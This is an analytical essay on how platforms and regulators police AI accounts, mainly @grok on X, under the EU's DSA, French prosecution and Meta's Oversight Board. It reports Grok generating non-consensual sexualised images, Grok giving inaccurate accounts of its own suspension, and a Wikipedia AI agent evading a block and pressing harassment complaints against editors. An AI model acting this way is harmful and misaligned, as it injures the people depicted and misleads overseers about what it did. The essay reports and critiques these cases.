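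The prosecutors' known evidence is thin. According to Le Monde, they read several of Musk's posts as encouragement to make non-consensual images, because he had joked about Grok's ability to undress people and shared the bikini picture of himself. The rise in downloads fits their theory, but it would also fit if Musk had been careless, found the images funny and benefited from publicity he hadn't planned. To prove the theory, prosecutors would probably need internal messages or witnesses showing that Musk or his staff had planned the effect on the companies' value.

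If a scandal brings in users, the owner has a conflict of interest even if he did nothing to start it, because he has less reason to end it quickly.

Musk used X to attack the prosecutors after they contacted the American authorities, according to The Connexion's *Elon Musk criticises French officials after they share information with US counterparts*. In April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Justice Department had sent a letter refusing to help the French and accusing them of using their courts to interfere with an American business. Musk welcomed the news and wrote, "This needs to stop." The prosecutors said they knew of no such letter and stressed their independence, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026).

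Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended the interviews. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that on 7 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have stronger powers. A statement from the Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2026) lists offences that include distributing AI-generated sexual content depicting people without their consent, and denying crimes against humanity using Grok. The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp., xAI and xAI's holding company under formal investigation. This status makes someone an official suspect and can lead to a trial, but it isn't a finding of guilt. If they don't appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

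The judges don't seem to have announced a decision since. In late August, Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was using a book due out on 2 September to call for Musk's formal investigation. Brousse also led the investigation in which police arrested Telegram founder Pavel Durov in 2024. Her experience with platform owners is an advantage, but arguing a pending case in a book makes it easier for Musk to call the case political.

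### Meta and its Oversight Board

Meta has accepted a kind of outside judgement that X has not. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, hears appeals about posts after users have exhausted Meta's own appeals process. The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not.

The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) concerns a fake video of war damage in the Israeli city of Haifa. A Facebook page posted the video in June 2025, and it received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. The Board ruled that Meta should have added a label warning that the video was AI-made and likely to deceive people on an important matter.

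A user had posted the video, but the Board also criticised how Meta handles its own AI tools. It was concerned by reports that Meta labelled only some of these tools' output and inconsistently applied C2PA, an industry standard for embedding a record of a file's origin in the file. It recommended that Meta add such a record and an invisible watermark when its tools create content.

Labelling the output of its own AI tools ought to be one of the easiest parts of self-policing for Meta, because it knows what those tools have made and doesn't face the difficulty of detecting another company's fake video. However, the Board relied on outside reports, so its decision doesn't establish how much of the output went unlabelled.

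The case does show that an outsider's questions can lead a company to act. Meta investigated the accounts behind the page only after the Board asked about them, and then disabled three. It had also declined to label the video after the Board took the case, saying too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

The Board's powers only partly cover an AI account. If @meta.ai insulted someone on Threads and Meta rejected a report about it, the Board could plausibly review that decision as it would for any other public post, although its procedures are designed for posts written by users. A private answer from Meta AI would be harder to review, because there is no post to remove or restore. The Board could advise Meta to retrain the model or rewrite its internal chatbot standards, but couldn't require it to do either.

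### Who appoints, who pays and who can compel

An outside check is worth little if the company chooses the checker, controls its funding and can ignore the result. The available remedies differ considerably on these points.

| Remedy | Who appoints | Who pays | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance function (DSA, Article 41) | The company | The company | Nothing directly, but it can warn senior management |
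| Yearly audit (DSA, Article 37) | The company | The company | Access to data, and a written response to recommendations |
| Outside appeals body under the DSA | A national regulator certifies it and the user chooses it | Mostly the platform | Nothing binding |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The Board's own trust | Meta, through the trust | Removal, restoration or labelling of a post |
| Regulator's access to logs | The state | The state, and the largest platforms through an EU fee | Records, explanations and inspections |
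| Separation of platform and operator | The owner, unless a law or court requires it | The company | Depends on the powers that moderators receive |

Article 41 requires a compliance function that is independent of the company's operations. Its head reports directly to the management body, which must approve the head's removal. This protects a compliance officer from a product manager who wants to launch an image editor quickly, but offers little protection from Musk, because X's senior managers ultimately answer to him.

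Auditors are more independent of the company, although it chooses and pays them. Article 37 forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long the same firm can audit the company. If the auditors recommend changes, the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. So X could reject a recommendation to restrict @grok, but it would have to give its reasons in writing.

Auditors check X's risk assessment as part of the audit, so they should notice if X has left out a whole feature. X's risk reports left out Grok. Vergnolle, who studied the reports, doesn't write about the audits, so it is unclear whether any auditor examined Grok or objected to its absence.

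Even a willing auditor may be unable to test for the most serious risk, that a model can generate child abuse material, because a successful test may itself produce an image that is illegal to possess under American law. DiResta and Szóka support a proposal to protect good-faith testers from liability, and would extend that protection to outside auditors. They also want independent auditors to check whether the training data contain illegal material.

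Appeals bodies are better suited to disputes over single posts. They could tell X that one picture should come down, but they could not find out why @grok keeps making similar ones.

Giving a regulator access to logs would do more, because the state appoints the regulator and can punish a company that refuses. Under the DSA, the European Commission can demand data, require explanations of algorithms and inspect premises. These powers would work best if companies also had to keep the logs behind each public reply for a fixed period. Such logs raise fewer privacy problems than they might seem to, since the user's request and the answer are already public and a regulator wouldn't need anyone's private chats.

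The French case shows that investigators have limited power to compel cooperation from abroad. They could search an office in Paris, but Musk didn't attend his interview, and if the Wall Street Journal's report is right, American officials wouldn't help them get evidence in the United States. The Commission has an advantage because it can fine X for withholding records, wherever X keeps them.

Legal separation alone does very little, since Musk controlled both X and xAI even when they were separate companies. It would help more if X's moderators could suspend @grok without permission from the people who run it and had to publish their reasons. Musk dismissed the account's brief suspension in August 2025 as an error. Perhaps it was, but if moderators had suspended the account on purpose, they would have needed protection from that response.

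Selling either X or xAI to a different owner would remove the conflict of interest, but X could then no longer correct the model itself, and that ability is the best argument for self-policing. X could still keep the account suspended until the operator fixed the fault, as it can with any outside developer's bot.

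## What sanctions, notice and appeal mean when the speaker is not human

Suspending an outside developer's bot gives the developer a reason to fix it, but when X suspends @grok, the people who could fix it work for the same corporate group as X, and the model itself loses nothing. A person suspended for a week misses the audience, remembers what caused the suspension and can decide not to risk another. When @grok is reinstated, its model has the same training and, unless someone has edited them, the same instructions.

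After its suspension in August 2025, @grok told users that X had suspended it for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It cited the International Court of Justice and the United Nations in support, according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025). If that statement was the offence, 20 minutes offline did not stop @grok from repeating it.

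Pausing an agent can still be useful. In July 2025, a pause gave xAI's staff time to find the cause of Grok's antisemitic replies, but the repair is what improved later ones. Publicity about an offence can lead an agent to repeat it, as when Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" jokes on the web and repeated the name.

### What each measure changes

Deleting a post helps the person it depicts but has almost no effect on what @grok posts next, apart from removing one item the model might find in a search.

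A label leaves the post up and warns readers about it. That may be enough for a wrong figure in a political argument, as long as the label gives the right one. A "Made by AI" label would tell readers little about a post from an account called Grok. Labels do not remedy the harm from sexualised images of real people. *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, the Oversight Board's June 2026 decision about a video on Instagram, attributes the harm to people sharing and viewing such images, not only to people believing them. The Board also rejected Meta's choice to show the video only to adults, because the video could still circulate.

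Blocking a post in one country can satisfy a court there, but it does little for a target whose friends or colleagues elsewhere can still see it. Limiting a feature to certain countries or to paying users reduces the number of people who can request later posts, but anyone who still has access gets the same result as before.

Switching a feature off is the most reliable way to change later posts. If @grok can't edit photographs, it can't undress the people in them, but users lose harmless edits too. Changing the system prompt is quick and affects every later reply, but the results are hard to predict, and users can often get a model to ignore its instructions. Retraining takes longer but can change the model's tendency to break the rules, so it should work better when a user sets a hostile tone. It can also introduce new faults, so the company has to retest the model.

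The most X can do is suspend Perplexity's bot until the company retrains its model or rewrites its prompt. X's corporate group can make those changes to @grok directly, so it has less excuse for only deleting its posts.

Punishing the user who wrote the prompt changes who makes the requests. This is worthwhile when a few people make many of them, as in the Delft data, but it doesn't change the tool for everyone else.

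Article 23 of the EU's DSA requires a platform to warn and then temporarily suspend users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content" (Council of the EU, 2022). The platform must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, their seriousness and, where possible, the user's intention. These factors usually help to separate people who persistently offend from those who made a mistake. With @grok, the number and the share conflict, because the account can post thousands of illegal images that are still a tiny share of its output. There may also be no intention to identify. A regulator who thought that Article 23 applied to @grok would have to decide whether the number or the share mattered more.

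### What Grok says about itself

@grok gave conflicting accounts of its suspension in August 2025. NDTV reported that in one post it wrote that it "was never suspended" and that a screenshot of the suspension notice was fake. In other posts it blamed antisemitic replies or its statements about Gaza. It told an AFP reporter that xAI had loosened its filters in July and that Musk and xAI were "censoring me".

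A model answers a question about its own suspension as it answers any other, by generating likely text from the request, its training and whatever it can find. Unless X gives it the records of the decision, it has no better information than the person asking, but its answer sounds like testimony because it is in the first person. In May 2025, the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have changed its system prompt. According to AFP, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, a guess that anyone following the news could have made.

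The apology of 31 December 2025 is an even clearer case, because a user had asked for it. @grok posted that it deeply regretted generating a sexualised image of two girls three days earlier, and signed off "Sincerely, Grok". The regret reflects the user's request, and @grok might well have posted a defiant refusal to apologise if someone had asked for that instead. Defector's *Who's Responsible For Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Producing On-Demand Child Sexual Abuse* compared the apology to the poem in a greeting card and criticised Reuters for quoting @grok as if it were a person.

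The apology also included the claim that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Nobody at xAI needed to approve that sentence, so it isn't evidence of a review. The next day @grok wrote that it had "reviewed recent interactions" and found "isolated cases" of images showing minors in minimal clothing. CCDH later estimated that tens of thousands of sexualised images appeared to show children, so a reporter who relied on "isolated" would have badly misled readers.

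Nobody with authority at the company had decided to issue the explanations or the apology, so they were not company statements in the ordinary sense. The company may still be liable for what such posts contain. The Hamburg court held xAI responsible for a false claim about Campact without asking whether any employee had approved it. So a post by @grok about itself proves only that the account published those words, which may matter in court even if they are false.

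Readers have a harder time telling the AI agent's posts from xAI's real statements because xAI has published both through the same account. It could avoid most of this confusion by using a separate account for anything its staff write.

### One report under the DSA

Suppose @grok answers a stranger's request by posting an edited picture of a woman in the EU. The picture is illegal where she lives, and she reports it to X.

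Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content. She has to explain why the picture is illegal, say where it is and confirm that she is reporting in good faith. She also has to give her name and email address, unless the report concerns child sexual abuse. X must confirm that it has received the report, decide on it promptly and objectively, and tell her the decision and how to challenge it. If software handled the report, X must tell her that too.

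She should report the picture as illegal, because Article 16 doesn't cover reports that a post merely breaks the platform's own rules (Husovec 2024, *Fair Moderation Process*). If the picture is lawful but breaks X's rules, she can still use X's ordinary reporting button, but Article 16 doesn't entitle her to an answer.

What happens next depends on X's decision and on who counts as a "recipient of the service", which the DSA defines as a natural or legal person who uses the service.

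| | If X removes the picture | If X leaves it up |
|---|---|---|
| Target who reported it | Notice of the decision | Notice of the decision; may complain to X, an outside body or a court |
| Prompting user | Statement of reasons and appeal, if he "provided" the picture | Nothing to appeal |
| Operator (xAI) | Statement of reasons and appeal, if it holds the account as a separate company | Nothing to appeal |
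| The AI model | Nothing | Nothing |

The model is neither a natural nor a legal person, so X owes it no statement of reasons and it can't appeal. It could draft a complaint, but a person or company would have to submit it.

The target doesn't receive a statement of reasons under Article 17, because X hasn't restricted anything she posted. But her right to complain is fairly secure. Article 20 lets people who report illegal content challenge the decision on their report. That right doesn't depend on who provided the content, so she would keep it even if a court decided that @grok's posts were X's own speech. She could also use it if X had removed the picture in only one country.

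The prompting user is a recipient of the service, but it is unclear whether he "provided" the picture. He wrote the request and perhaps supplied the photograph, but the model generated the picture. If X stands by its comparison of prompting to uploading, it should also send the user a statement of reasons and let him appeal. This would matter to a user who asked for an edit of her own photograph and had the result removed because X wrongly assumed it showed someone else. The case for a statement and an appeal is much stronger if X suspends the user's account because of his request, since he certainly wrote it.

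xAI is a legal person, and sharing an owner with X doesn't seem to stop it from being a recipient. Article 6 withdraws the hosting exemption when a recipient acts under the platform's control, which would make little sense if a controlled company could never be a recipient. Husovec adds that a platform must follow the DSA's moderation procedures even after it has lost the exemption. So if xAI holds the @grok account, X probably has to send it a statement of reasons for each post it removes on the grounds that the post is illegal or breaks X's rules. If the company that provides X holds the account itself, there is no separate recipient and this argument fails.

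Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database as well as to the affected user, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Outsiders could therefore count the removals and see the grounds for them, even if a letter from X to xAI might seem pointless in itself.

If X leaves the picture up, the target has at least six months to complain to X free of charge. Under Article 20, X can't leave the decision entirely to software. Under Article 21, she can also take the dispute to a certified outside body of her choice, for free or a nominal fee. If she wins, X pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to cover X's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

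The outside body's decision isn't binding, and the body normally has 90 days to reach it, or up to 180 in a very complex case. That may be acceptable for a dispute about a suspended account, but it is far too slow for a sexualised picture, because most of the people who see it will probably do so in the first few days. The woman pictured can go to court at any stage, but that costs more.

### Whether reports work

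These rights are worth little if nobody acts on a report. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Fontana and colleagues cite, describes an audit of how X responds to reports. The researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of people who don't exist, then posed as the people shown and reported 25 images as non-consensual nudity and 25 as breaches of copyright. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks.

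X also temporarily suspended all five accounts that had posted the images in the copyright group, but did not penalize the five in the nudity group. The audit was small, and images from the same account aren't fully independent tests, but a 25-to-0 result is hard to attribute to chance.

The copyright route is a poor substitute for a working complaint system. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so a woman may be able to claim copyright in the original if @grok edits her selfie, but generally not if a friend took the picture. She would also have to give X her full name and address.

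Those results describe X in 2024, and American law has changed since. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid report. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. If each ignored report counted as one violation, ignoring 25 valid reports could cost X about $1.3 million. X now has a dedicated form for these reports that people in the United States can use without an account, and the company promises to tell them the outcome.

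Nobody seems to have repeated the audit since the new duty began, so it is unclear how well the form works. The copyright results give some reason for optimism because they suggest that X acts on reports when the law requires it. But Li told Hindi that survivors still have to find the images, document them, report them and start again when the images reappear. Fontana and colleagues report that victims in a later study by Li and others often found platforms' reporting systems opaque, hostile and ineffective.

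Some victims can't report at all. In the June 2026 Oversight Board case, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear briefly visible. Two users reported it as pornography, and one of them, a friend of the woman, appealed when Meta left it up. Nobody at Meta reviewed the reports or the appeal until the Board took up the case. The friend told the Board that the video was an AI-made impersonation and that the woman had already closed her account.

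Meta then concluded that the video broke no rule. It said it had no indication that the woman was real, because she hadn't reported the video herself. If she had, Meta would have removed it. The Oversight Board overturned the decision, finding that AI-made sexualised impersonation is non-consensual by default. It also recommended that users be able to name trusted friends or relatives who can report such images for them.

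Meta's objection to third-party reports is reasonable, because it can't easily tell whether they speak for the woman, and someone could use false reports to remove pictures that an adult had chosen to share. Letting users name trusted contacts in advance deals with this. But it wouldn't obviously have helped the woman in this case, who no longer had an account, or anyone who had never expected to need such a contact. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to consider also accepting reports from users who recognise a person who has no account.

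X could solve part of this problem more easily for @grok's posts. The thread often contains the original photograph and a request about "her", so a reviewer can see that the picture shows a real person and that someone other than that person probably asked for it. X could also search for other edits of the same photograph after a single report. Fontana and colleagues recommend ways to detect repeated targeting of one person, which would spare her from reporting each picture.

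### An agent with an outside operator

Wikipedia had none of X's conflicts of interest when it dealt with a rule-breaking AI account in March 2026. The account, TomWikiAssist, was writing new articles. When volunteers recognised its text as AI-generated, the account replied that it was an AI agent built with Anthropic's model Claude, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. An editor stopped the agent by posting a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features. Another editor blocked the account, and Gizmodo confirms that the block was indefinite.

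A few days later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what its purpose was. The account could still edit that page, and it answered at length and named its supposed operator. An editor tried the safety string again, but it no longer worked. The account then posted a complaint that editors had been uncivil and harassed it, and asked an uninvolved editor to file the complaint formally. In response, editors removed its access to the talk page.

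One editor found evidence in the agent's public code that its operator had changed the code between the two uses of the safety string. So someone outside Wikipedia could alter the agent's behaviour while volunteers were arguing with its output. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identified the operator as Covexent's chief technology officer. The agent later published blog posts criticising the editors. Republic World's *Wikipedia Banned an AI Bot from Writing Articles* notes that the operator may have influenced these posts, so they are no better evidence of what the AI "felt" than Grok's apology was.

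Wikipedia's blocking policy describes blocks as a way to prevent damage, not to punish. This suits an AI account well, because a block can prevent damage even if it doesn't change the model. The volunteers could block the agent without losing money or users, but they had to work out who was running it and couldn't repair it. X knows who runs @grok, and its corporate group can repair the account, but X's moderators aren't as independent as the volunteers. An account like AskPerplexity is easier to police than either, since its operator is known and X doesn't own it.

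### Whether an AI account should have an appeal

A platform can wrongly remove a good post by an AI account. Suppose someone asks @grok whether a minister's claim about hospital waiting times is true, and it correctly answers no. Many of the minister's supporters report the reply, and software removes it. The person who asked and everyone else reading the thread lose a correct answer, while the model loses nothing. Asking again may not help, because the software may remove the new answer too.

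The same interest is at stake when a government is behind the removal. The Istanbul magistrate who blocked Grok's posts about a deputy minister also blocked news reports on the subject. The judge in the Character.AI case in Florida recognised a similar interest when she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

Readers' interests are a good reason to allow an appeal, but they don't require it to be in the AI's name. Someone who thinks a model has interests of its own might disagree, but they would need to explain what Grok loses when X deletes one of its replies.

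Letting the AI itself appeal would also create practical problems. An agent can write a complaint in seconds and keep writing them all day. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to stop processing complaints, for a time, from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones. But platforms must first give a warning and assess each case, which takes staff time that people already struggle to get. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that users whose accounts Meta had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. It would be perverse to make these users compete with @grok for a human reviewer.

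The prompting user is better placed to appeal on behalf of readers, since he asked for the answer and knows why he wanted it. The DSA doesn't clearly give him a right to appeal, and other readers have an even weaker claim to one. The time limit for complaints starts when the platform informs someone of its decision, and X doesn't have to inform people who only read a post. X could let the prompting user challenge the removal of any reply he requested, except those with sexualised images of other people, so that appeals aren't used to restore abuse.

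Outside operators, by contrast, need an appeal because the platform may be their competitor. AskPerplexity competes with @grok to answer questions on X, so X would gain by suspending it on a pretext. As a legal person that uses X, Perplexity can already demand a statement of reasons under the DSA, complain to X and take the dispute to an outside body.
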